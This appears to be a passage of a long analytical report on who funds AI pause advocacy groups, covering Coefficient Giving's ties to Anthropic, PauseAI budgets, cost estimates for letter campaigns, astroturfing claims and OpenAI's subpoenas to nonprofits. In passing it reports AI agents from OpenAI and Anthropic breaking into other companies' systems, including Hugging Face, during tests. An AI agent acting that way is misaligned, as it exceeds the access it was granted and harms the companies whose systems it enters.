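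Public criticism carries little risk for a funder, so it is weak evidence of independence. Supporting rules that the companies oppose would carry more risk, but Muehlhauser's post does not show whether Anthropic fought those rules as hard as its competitors did. A proper test of Elmore's claim would compare the funder's treatment of Anthropic's critics with its treatment of OpenAI's, but nobody seems to have published one.

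Elmore's broader complaint is easier to defend. She argues that effective altruists, whose movement Coefficient Giving grew out of, dismiss a pause because they worry about their reputation with AI companies and access to them. Some of Coefficient Giving's grantees do need that access. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. A funder of such work has a practical reason to keep its distance from people who chain OpenAI's doors shut, regardless of which company it hopes will win.

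### Ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy has close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. He was still at Open Philanthropy in 2023, when Elmore says its staff turned her away. The ties are older than Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

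Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds and holds an estimated 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the company, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. It also reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because the wiki relies heavily on machine-compiled summaries. If the transfer happened, he can no longer profit personally from those shares, but his charitable budget would still grow if Anthropic's value rose.

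Future donors could strengthen the connection. Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion combined if the company went public at its valuation at the time, more than five times the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away so far. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the main channels for this money.

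Berger rejects the label, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith that his organisation had no personal stake in the rivalry between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said he had no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give through it, since they would decide as individuals. But a halt would hurt both companies, and even an adviser with no stake in their rivalry has a reason to avoid offending either if it hopes to attract their shareholders.

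### Why a tie does not prove a motive

Tallinn also invested in Anthropic, yet he and Moskovitz are the two donors behind PauseAI Global's 2026 grant. A shareholding alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a donor will refuse to fund pause groups. This does not rule out bias among Open Philanthropy's staff in 2023.

The influence of Karnofsky's marriage is harder to assess, because no one in a comparable position has made the opposite choice. His family would gain from Anthropic's success, but he presumably also trusted the judgement of people who worked there, and that may well have mattered more than money. Someone who believes his friends and relatives are building AI carefully can sincerely conclude that careful companies are the best hope and that a pause is a distraction. Elmore would consider such a person captured by the industry, even though he would think himself well informed.

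Ordinary reasons could also explain the refusal. In 2023 PauseAI US had no charitable status, Elmore was working largely alone, and the funder mostly paid for research and training. A cautious grantmaker with no connection to Anthropic would probably have said no. One reader told Elmore that the disagreement was about a few uncertain questions, such as whether a pause movement would win public support and how much safety work is possible inside the companies. She replied that it was more fundamental, and that effective altruists took cooperation with the companies for granted.

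Social and financial ties can bias a decision without anyone intending it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors from Anthropic could steer the field without coordinating, because they share information, friends and a financial interest. This would happen only if enough of them agreed, and the post concedes that some may fund work close to PauseAI's. The argument is a prediction about money that has mostly not arrived, so it cannot explain a refusal in 2023.

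### When one funder dominates

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates for 2025 add up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent. The estimates omit the Future of Life Institute, and adding all of the institute's grants would lower that share to 69 per cent. The forecast that Coefficient Giving will make $1 billion of AI safety grants in 2026 looks too high, because TNW reports that the organisation is on track to give $2 billion to all causes, with half going to global health charities.

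In 2024, Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That was about 15 per cent of its total for the year, which was roughly $650 million, judging by the growth reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A critic in the discussion under Muehlhauser's post put Good Ventures' share at 95 per cent, counting only money that the organisation's advice had really moved. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team.

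Elmore claims that many effective altruists took their cues from Open Philanthropy when they dismissed her. Some deference is rational for small donors without research staff, who can treat a grant from the largest funder as a sign of quality and its absence as a warning. But Muehlhauser says the advised donors turn down most of his team's recommendations. The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn also backed pause groups without waiting for Coefficient Giving, so its caution never cut off all of these groups' funding.

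A funder's dominance can also affect what its own staff believe. The same critic argued that staff who must stay on good terms with one donor will gradually misjudge projects that donor finds embarrassing, because people dislike recommending grants the donor will refuse. The claim is plausible but almost impossible to check from outside. Muehlhauser's account is somewhat reassuring, since he describes plenty of disagreement among staff and recommends work to other donors when Good Ventures does not want it.

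Groups close to the excluded ones have a reason to be careful whether or not the funder would punish them. The commentator who called funding AI Safety Camp political suicide was wrong about the decision, but a charity director who shared that belief might still avoid appearing at a protest. She would lose nothing by staying away, while attending could cost her most of her budget if the funder objected. No one has documented a group dropping a partnership with PauseAI for this reason, but few directors would publicize doing so.

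The funder could easily reduce this guesswork by publishing its position. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that such an important donor should be open about which areas it will not fund, because people choose careers partly on that basis. Knowing this, someone who wants to organise protests might instead take a well-paid job and donate to them. In its governance call, however, Coefficient Giving told applicants not to expect feedback on most first-stage proposals.

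Lack of money can also leave a group with a poor record, which funders then use to justify refusing it. Elmore complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. Coefficient Giving asks for a history of successful work, which a group can rarely build without paid staff. PauseAI Global may be able to build that history with its 2026 grant.

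## The case for giving pause groups much more money

PauseAI's leaders believe cautious funders have misjudged what AI policy lacks. Like the Future of Life Institute, they think politicians who already accept the case for controlling frontier AI need pressure from organised voters. Almost nobody pays to organise those voters, they argue, so the next dollar should do more there than in research or lobbying. Some independent donors agree, including Michael Dickens, whose published estimates favour pause groups only if a donor already doubts that technical research will make AI safe in time. The chance of changing policy is also so uncertain that the same gift can look excellent or nearly worthless.

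### Politicians who agree and do nothing

Da Rui and Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on the dangers of AI. She believes most of it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about the issue. Matilda da Rui, who works for PauseAI's federation, and Fournes say they saw a real example at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

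One politician's remark is weak evidence, since asking for public support is also a polite way to decline. Stronger evidence comes from an Australian volunteer's experience, where a politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were worried about its harms.

On this view, the letters don't need to be eloquent, because policy experts make the argument. The letters show how many voters care enough about the issue to write and may remember it at the next election.

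PauseAI lists five conditions for an international pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical plan, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. It claims to help with the mandate, the political will and the response to events, and leaves the rest to scientists and policy organisations. It also argues that funding must come early, because a shocking AI accident might create a brief political opportunity that only an existing movement could use. This argument is hard to test, because an ineffective movement can look the same for years as one that is waiting for its opportunity.

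PauseAI US says its work can do good even without a treaty. It expects most of its benefit to come from widening the range of ideas that voters and officials take seriously, which would make milder safety rules easier to pass. Jason, one of its smaller donors, also liked its willingness to talk about mass job losses, which he thought the public found easier to grasp than extinction.

### What PauseAI Global would buy

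In June 2026 PauseAI Global published three possible budgets:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two training conferences a year, with no room for the conferences to grow |
| About $1 million | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising; two more regional organisers; larger conferences; start-up money for new chapters, especially in Asia |
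| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two; senior public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU; a content team; a chief of staff; the first paid campaigns; roughly ten times as much for chapters |

An earlier, undated plan from PauseAI began with a budget that assumed no new money. Almost everyone was a volunteer, and the group had about €90,000 in the bank. The plan's largest budget, €1.2 million or more, would have paid for national chapters and a public relations agency. The group's largest proposed budget has since more than doubled.

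If the full $1.5 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrives, it would pay for about eighteen months of the $1 million plan or five months of the $3.5 million plan. New donors would then be paying mainly for expansion, whereas the June appeal asked them to prevent a closure.

Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years" with ten times its resources. PauseAI had spent less than $200,000 a year on average, so he was asking for under $2 million a year. PauseAI US also set out to raise $1 million for 2026 to build a reserve and hire beyond its staff of three, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

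### A donor who compared the alternatives

Dickens reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, which covered 77 organisations, and found that the work of getting policies adopted was neglected. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) then compared the groups he might fund himself and planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US.

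He chose it because he had found better research on protests than on lobbying, although his favourite ways of reducing extinction risk were talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. Most of the evidence about lobbying comes from lobbyists, whom he did not trust to judge their own work. He also liked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he preferred advocacy to policy research. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, was another favourite, but it had not answered his questions about its finances.

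Tax rules also narrowed his choice. Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which cannot support political groups. He therefore ranked PauseAI US first among American charities, not among all AI policy organisations. His tentative favourite among the organisations the fund could not support was ControlAI, which also campaigns for a pause. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* urges donors to give up the tax deduction, because political advocacy is much shorter of money than research. Donors who accept that argument have less reason to choose PauseAI US, whose charitable status limits its lobbying.

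Dickens gave three reasons for his choice:

- Only PauseAI US and Stop AI organised protests against AI in the United States, and he doubted that Stop AI's disruptive tactics worked.
- Only PauseAI US ran letter-writing campaigns about particular bills, such as a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation.
- No grantmaker was supporting PauseAI US.

The Future of Life Institute's $200,000 grant removed the last reason six months later.

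He acknowledged that the case for protest was weak. PauseAI US's demonstrations had produced no large visible effect in a year, which he counted as weak evidence against them. The good studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones. He thought most of the protests' value lay in a small chance that they would grow a lot, perhaps after an alarming event. For anyone who thinks they will stay small, the case for funding PauseAI US therefore rests mainly on its letters.

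### The price of a changed vote

Dickens estimated the value of letters in *Writing Your Representatives*, in six steps:

1. He started with two experiments that randomly chose which state legislators would receive messages in favour of a bill. In New Hampshire, about three emails to each legislator raised support by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, phone calls raised it by 12 points.
2. He reduced these effects to be cautious and worked out how much one message changes the vote.
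3. He used congressional voting records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would reverse a result.
4. He multiplied the change per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that each one-point shift reverses the result. Changing one result in Michigan would take about 17,000 messages.
5. He scaled this up to the population of the United States and doubled it, because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature. Changing one result in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages.
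6. He put a price on the time that people spend writing. The cost came to $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress.

These are his middle estimates, and his 90 per cent range for Congress runs from $4 million to $500 million.

Dickens's dollar figures depend heavily on how he valued the writers' time. His $58 million for 2.2 million messages comes to about $26 each, because he assumed that the writers were like his readers, who mostly earn more than average. But a donor to PauseAI US pays for staff to persuade people to write, not for the writers' time, so she needs to know how many extra letters each dollar produces, which the estimate does not include. If PauseAI US spent its whole $440,000 budget on letters, it would have to generate about 16,700 extra ones a year to match Dickens's $26 each. For comparison, PauseAI France's campaign on AI and jobs produced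 an estimated 1,000 or more emails.

Generalizing from state legislatures to Congress is also shaky. State legislators may hear from few people, whereas members of Congress were receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. In Michigan, legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to change their votes than those who got 22, so extra messages may soon stop helping. Dickens says his model applies only to campaigns of normal size, and he calls his belief in them weak to moderate.

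Changing a vote would also achieve much less than a pause. Dickens had in mind federal versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state AI safety laws that he considers far too weak to prevent extinction. He thinks he would still pay $58 million for such a law because it would be a step in the right direction.

His preference for policy over technical research comes from an older calculation in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), which compared a donation to a vote, since a vote matters only if the result is close. He guessed that making advanced AI reliably safe would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion, though both figures could be very wrong. With those figures, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic ones, it was more than 1,000 times as cost-effective. Research was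 more cost-effective if researchers had a roughly even chance of succeeding without government help.

He admitted that he had decided to fund policy before building this model and would have changed the model if its results had contradicted his view. He would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs had produced results that fit his beliefs. The model therefore explains well why he prefers policy, but it gives other people little reason to agree.

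### How the chance of influence changes the verdict

Suppose a donor gives PauseAI US the $1 million it wants and values a federal AI safety law at $58 million, the price Dickens thinks he would pay. The gift is worth the chance that it changes the result multiplied by $58 million:

| Chance that $1 million secures the law | Value of the gift | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $58,000 | $0.06 |
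| 0.5% | $290,000 | $0.29 |
| 1.7% | About $1 million | About $1 |
| 5% | $2.9 million | $2.90 |
| 10% | $5.8 million | $5.80 |

The gift breaks even if it has about a 1.7 per cent chance of changing a result. Nobody knows the real chance well enough to say whether it is higher or lower. If the gift paid for letters at the prices Dickens gives, his range of $4 million to $500 million per changed result would put the chance between 0.2 and 25 per cent.

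A donor who thinks a treaty would save humanity will value it at far more than $58 million. If she values it at $10 billion, $1 million is well spent even if it raises the chance of a treaty by only one in ten thousand. Colbourn, in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, reasons similarly when he calls the success of groups like PauseAI "pretty much the only way we're going to survive the next 5-10 years". But valuing a treaty this highly makes every organisation that could help bring one about look worth funding, so to choose between PauseAI and ControlAI she still has to compare what each can do with the money.

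### Low spending is not evidence of value

Fournes calls PauseAI's tiny budget the "single most convincing reason" to fund it. The budget shows neglect, but donors may have neglected an activity because it works badly. Even if the first $1 million is well spent, the next $2.5 million may not be. For example, if the first $1 million created a 2 per cent chance of passing a law worth $58 million, it would be worth $1.16 million. If the next $2.5 million added another 2 percentage points, it would also be worth $1.16 million, less than half its cost.

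PauseAI replies by pointing to its record: the London march, the Brussels conference, and a campaign in which twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. These are impressive results for the money. However, da Rui and Fournes concede that volunteers and chapters did most of the planning and work behind the visible successes of early 2026, before the new professional structure was in place. The record is therefore good evidence that small sums help volunteers, but much weaker evidence that a larger paid staff would achieve proportionately more.

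Donors also have to rely heavily on PauseAI's own account of its successes. The group said that people who joined the London march because of AI's present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. Someone who attended replied that each table had only listed its concerns, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march.

### Whether public opinion matters here

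A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought PauseAI was well worth funding but doubted that politicians need public pressure. The American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. The commenter suspected that people with access to the White House had more influence than a movement, and noted that legislators can already learn what voters think from opinion polls.

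Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure. He argued that an international pause is different because it has to bind a rich industry for years, and a president can reverse a predecessor's overnight decision just as quickly. His argument is a good reason to want public support once a pause exists, but a weaker reason to think that public support will bring one about.

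Another reader liked PauseAI's strategy but had not donated, because the federation does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. This reader guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers began it as if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is right and American campaigning breaks even at $1 million, the same sum spent in Australia would return about 33 cents on the dollar. Australian volunteers replied that their country has ties to both powers, and that countries outside the rivalry could propose terms that neither side would see as surrender. They also said they cannot lobby Congress.

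### Drift and capture

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that movements are hard to steer once they exist. People join for specific demands, so changing those demands feels like betrayal and often splits the movement. He thinks AI safety's ideas and demands are particularly bad at holding an audience.

A more worrying possibility is that someone else takes over the movement. One commenter passed on an argument from a group chat, without fully endorsing it, that campaigners with little political skill gather public anger about AI, which more skilled politicians or companies then use for their own ends. AI companies might, for instance, set up a sham regulator that stops their competitors' research but not their own. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency meant to restrain the railways, which may have ended up helping them suppress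 competition.

Da Rui replied that a precise demand is harder to hijack than general anger. PauseAI also requires chapters to follow a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules protect the name but cannot stop supporters from following someone else. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its new members care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, so many of them could plausibly leave for a campaign about jobs or data centres.

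Keeping the demand narrow also has a drawback. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands about future superintelligence attract few people and that the movement needs a broad coalition to channel public anger into politics. PauseAI wants to be broad while staying focused on extinction. A larger budget would make that harder, because paid campaigns would bring in more people who had never heard its main argument.

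PauseAI's best reply is that public anger about AI is growing anyway. The commenter from CeSIA agreed, and thought a movement about catastrophic risk was better than having only campaigns about copyright or jobs. Preventing a movement is therefore not realistic. Donors can still doubt that PauseAI will be the group that shapes it.

### Two organisations with one name

Several readers thought PauseAI Global's appeal said too little about PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, who says Elmore has repeatedly attacked him on X, argued that nobody could judge one organisation without knowing the other's conduct and their shared history. He would give nothing to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, and nothing to PauseAI Global while it kept the PauseAI name and did not accurately describe the two groups' early links. But he had also told people with different priorities that giving to PauseAI US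 made sense for them.

A PauseAI staff member replied that the history was not central to an already long post and promised a fuller answer from Fournes. PauseAI later disendorsed the PauseAI US leadership, which at least answered Kasten's complaint that PauseAI had refused to object to the attacks. But as another reader had pointed out, the public will still credit or blame both groups for what either does as long as they share a name.

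Some people objected to Elmore's approach, but one potential donor, Caleb Biddulph, read her posts and thought it was probably good for the field to have someone confront people who work at AI companies. He also expected Anthropic's staff to give a lot of money to many other charities soon, but not to hers. Now that her group has a foundation grant, this may become the best argument that it is still neglected.

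A harsher critic, commenting on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, thought both groups, and especially PauseAI US, probably did more harm than good because they could not avoid actions that might badly backfire. The critic was also raising money for another organisation. If such a backfire is likely, a bigger budget would increase the harm.

### Growing tenfold

In late 2024, Elmore recommended her own group to Dickens, telling him that it was better run and that PauseAI Global could not handle growth. Her criticism that volunteers held leadership positions had some substance. Around twenty people shaped PauseAI Global's direction, and different ones turned up to each meeting. Since December 2025, a small paid team has replaced them, and senior volunteers have had an advisory council. The group has also started counting how many people take part in its campaigns, which it previously could not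 do.

PauseAI says volunteers now arrive faster than the federation as a whole can train them, and more organisers would clearly help. But its own theory of recruitment gives a reason to doubt a tenfold expansion. Da Rui and Fournes cite research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who took part differed from those who withdrew mainly in their personal ties to other participants and their organising experience. Such ties take time to form, and PauseAI itself says money cannot buy them, only the training, tools and local groups that support them.

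A cautious donor could therefore increase her support in stages, though Fournes would reply that a crisis may come too soon for this. The $1 million plan includes five new posts, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant could cover them for more than a year. Before paying for the $3.5 million plan, she could check whether PauseAI Global had filled those posts and whether its new organisers were starting local groups that lasted.

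## The claim that wealthy donors stand behind the activists

PauseAI wants larger budgets, which would depend mostly on rich people, and opponents of AI regulation already hold such donors against the movement. Some accuse billionaires of astroturfing, or secretly running a campaign that looks like a spontaneous citizens' movement. Others accuse AI companies and their investors of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect its own business. Still others suspect that commercial rivals or foreign governments use the activists to hold a competitor back.

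Someone can believe one of these accusations and reject the others. Donor records are good evidence of who pays, but much weaker evidence of why, and they don't show what donors and directors say to each other in private.

### Billionaires and a popular movement

Accusations of astroturfing increased in September 2026. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News that critics saw a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism" tied to Moskovitz. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" the same month, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The slogan and Michael's comment criticize a set of beliefs and are not evidence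 about who pays protesters.

The donor records make a better case than the slogans. If PauseAI Global receives the whole grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, its income since 2023 will come to about $2.3 million:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,017,000 | 44% |
| Future of Life Institute | About $486,000 | 21% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $480,000 | 21% |
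| Greg Colbourn | About $90,000 | 4% |
| Everyone else | About $250,000 | 11% |

(Euros converted at $1.15. The shares are rounded.)

Four donors would then have supplied about nine-tenths of the money. PauseAI Global is not funded mainly by small gifts from worried citizens.

But an astroturf campaign also needs a hidden sponsor who directs it. PauseAI Global lists its donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its recommendation. The protests also began before the money arrived. Joep Meindertsma staged his first about eighteen months before Colbourn's $90,000 gift. Volunteers, most of them unpaid, still do much of the work.

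Critics could reply that donors created the fear that motivates the volunteers. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute have paid for research, videos and journalism about AI risk, so some volunteers probably first came across the argument in something one of them funded. But the worry now extends far beyond the activists. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. AI companies have frightened people too. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

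The other groups' records have gaps. Public filings do not show who gave most of PauseAI US's 2024 income, PauseAI UK has anonymous donors, and Stop AI publishes no accounts. Any of the three could have a hidden sponsor, though this seems less likely for PauseAI UK, which had only enough money for three months.

### Irreplaceable

The charge is stronger against Irreplaceable, a newer campaign that wants AI paused and placed under public control. It launched on 28 August with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and began recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. It was offering organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. A PauseAI volunteer's stipend is worth about $2,400 a year.

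Irreplaceable's privacy page lists an education fund and an action fund but no donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship programme told effective altruists that Irreplaceable had come out of the Center. People in the field could therefore learn of the connection, but students could not tell from the campaign's own pages who paid for it.

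The problem is that a student who walks out cannot find out who paid for the leaflet. Paying organisers is not itself a problem, since trade unions have always done it, and a student who walks out because she fears for her career is sincere whoever paid. A shared employee does not prove that the Center finances or controls the campaign, because the Center may have lent him or helped a new organisation to start. Irreplaceable could settle the question by naming its donors.

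### What a shared funder proves

Critics often point to who funds whom. Glasspool Malone and Malone, in *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, describe "a surprisingly small and interconnected world" of billionaires, foundations, nonprofits and companies behind the push for AI regulation. They are right that it is small. Tallinn is a voting member of the Future of Life Institute's board and also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Encode, the Midas Project and now PauseAI Global.

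A line on a funding map often means only that a donor chose organisations that already agreed with him. They might say the same things without his money, though to fewer people. Coordination is a stronger claim, and evidence for it would include shared staff, joint plans or identical text published under several names on the same day.

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US share a name, make similar demands and have both relied on money from Colbourn and the Future of Life Institute. But they have competed for donations, and PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. If sharing donors does not lead even these two groups to cooperate, it is weak evidence that a think tank and a protest group are following one plan.

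Coefficient Giving, the main institution in Moskovitz's network, has made no publicly known grant to a pause group, which also weakens the claim that the network is behind the activists. Holly Elmore has complained about this lack of funding for years. Like many conservative critics, she thinks the money serves Anthropic's interests, but she believes that is why her group received none of it.

### Would an AI company gain from a pause?

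David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) claimed that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Glasspool Malone and Malone add that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars to influence rules that will bind its competitors too.

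The theory is sound for many ordinary regulations. An audit may cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so a rule requiring audits can ruin the small company while barely affecting the large one. A company that already carries out the required tests also gains an advantage over rivals that must catch up. Its investors could therefore profit by paying people to alarm legislators.

Allies of Anthropic do back PauseAI Global, if early investors count as allies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz invested in its first two. Together they will have supplied nearly two-thirds of PauseAI Global's income.

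How well the theory fits the groups' demands depends on the demand:

| Demand | Effect on a leading AI company |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rules and whistleblower protection, as in California's SB 53 | Adds modest costs, which may fall harder on less careful rivals |
| A slower pace, agreed between companies or governments | Reduces spending on the race and prolongs the life of existing models |
| PauseAI's treaty | Blocks more powerful models until an international agency permits them |
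| Stop AI's permanent ban | Destroys most of its products |

SB 53 is poorly suited to shutting out small competitors because its main duties fall on large AI companies. Stop AI's programme would ruin every leading developer, including Anthropic, so investors in those companies would have no financial reason to support it.

A slower pace deserves more suspicion. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year from their existing models and each spend $30 billion on training the next ones, mainly to avoid falling behind. If only one stops training, it loses its customers to the other, but if both stop, each keeps its customers and saves $30 billion a year. An agreement to slow down could work like a cartel, at least until investors noticed that the companies had given up their main source of growth.

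In 2026 the companies' leaders began asking for something similar. Reuters reported in August that more than 1,100 technology workers had signed a letter urging the American government to support international work on tools for managing the pace of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta. In September Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed a slower pace, but Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

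Defenders of pause groups can no longer argue that no AI company would want anything like what the activists want. But a chief executive who can openly ask for slower development has little need to secretly back a protest movement that asks for it.

The companies' version also leaves them more control. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could end that pause when it chose, whereas under PauseAI's treaty an international agency would decide when a pause ended.

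These objections don't rule out a subtler version of the capture theory, in which an investor in Anthropic might pay for the demand for a halt while expecting, and wanting, only milder rules. PauseAI US expects most of its benefit to come from making such rules easier to pass. But no known document shows Tallinn or Moskovitz reasoning this way, and it would be a risky way to make money. Moskovitz reportedly moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. A 0.1% fall in their value would cost the vehicle $500,000, more than his whole grant to PauseAI Global. Both men were also funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so fear of a catastrophe explains their gifts more simply.

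### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI pursued its suspicions about rivals in court. Elon Musk had sued to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy it. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. Court filings indicated that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the takeover, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on (Fortune, 2026). So OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether Musk was also behind the nonprofits that opposed its restructuring.

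In early August 2025 it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on Encode and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's own subpoena to his home at dinner time. By late October at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*:

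- Encode
- the Midas Project
- the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, also received one personally
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity
- Ekō, which campaigns against abuses by large corporations
- the San Francisco Foundation

None of the seven is a pause group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests the company sent to Encode so that people could judge their purpose, and thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned dealings with Musk or his associates, and two of those five also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which went much further, OpenAI asked for the identity of every Encode donor, with amounts and dates, all Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents about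 SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was one of three evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund track that supplied nearly all of Encode's 2025 grant. His scathing commentary therefore comes from an interested party, but the requests are in OpenAI's own words.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's opinion submitted to a court, supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said its funding was not fully public. He also said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents first and then negotiate. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary gave a broader reason in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, saying she wanted to know whether the critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors".

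Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk paid him, he would have replied "man I wish". His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI also suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The company's owners explained that they had named it after the street's old name.

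Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the recipients, made the most careful reply. He pointed out that Encode's brief had included information about its funding, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. All of them had criticised Musk, and they shared an opposition to OpenAI's restructuring.

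Musk was an important early donor to the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that received requests, so asking the institute about him was reasonable. Asking Encode for every document about a state bill was much harder to justify, even as an opening position for negotiation.

The subpoenas yielded little, and OpenAI is not known to have produced evidence that Musk or Meta was financing the campaign against its restructuring. In August, a magistrate judge complained about how much discovery OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge blocked further discovery into Musk's offer and Meta's involvement for the time being later that month. OpenAI still served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena on 2 October. Calvin says that Encode objected to handing over private communications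 and that OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused other requests before discovery closed.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about the filing deadline, it did not resolve any questions about the nonprofits' donors.

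The requests still burdened their recipients. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free, saving it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

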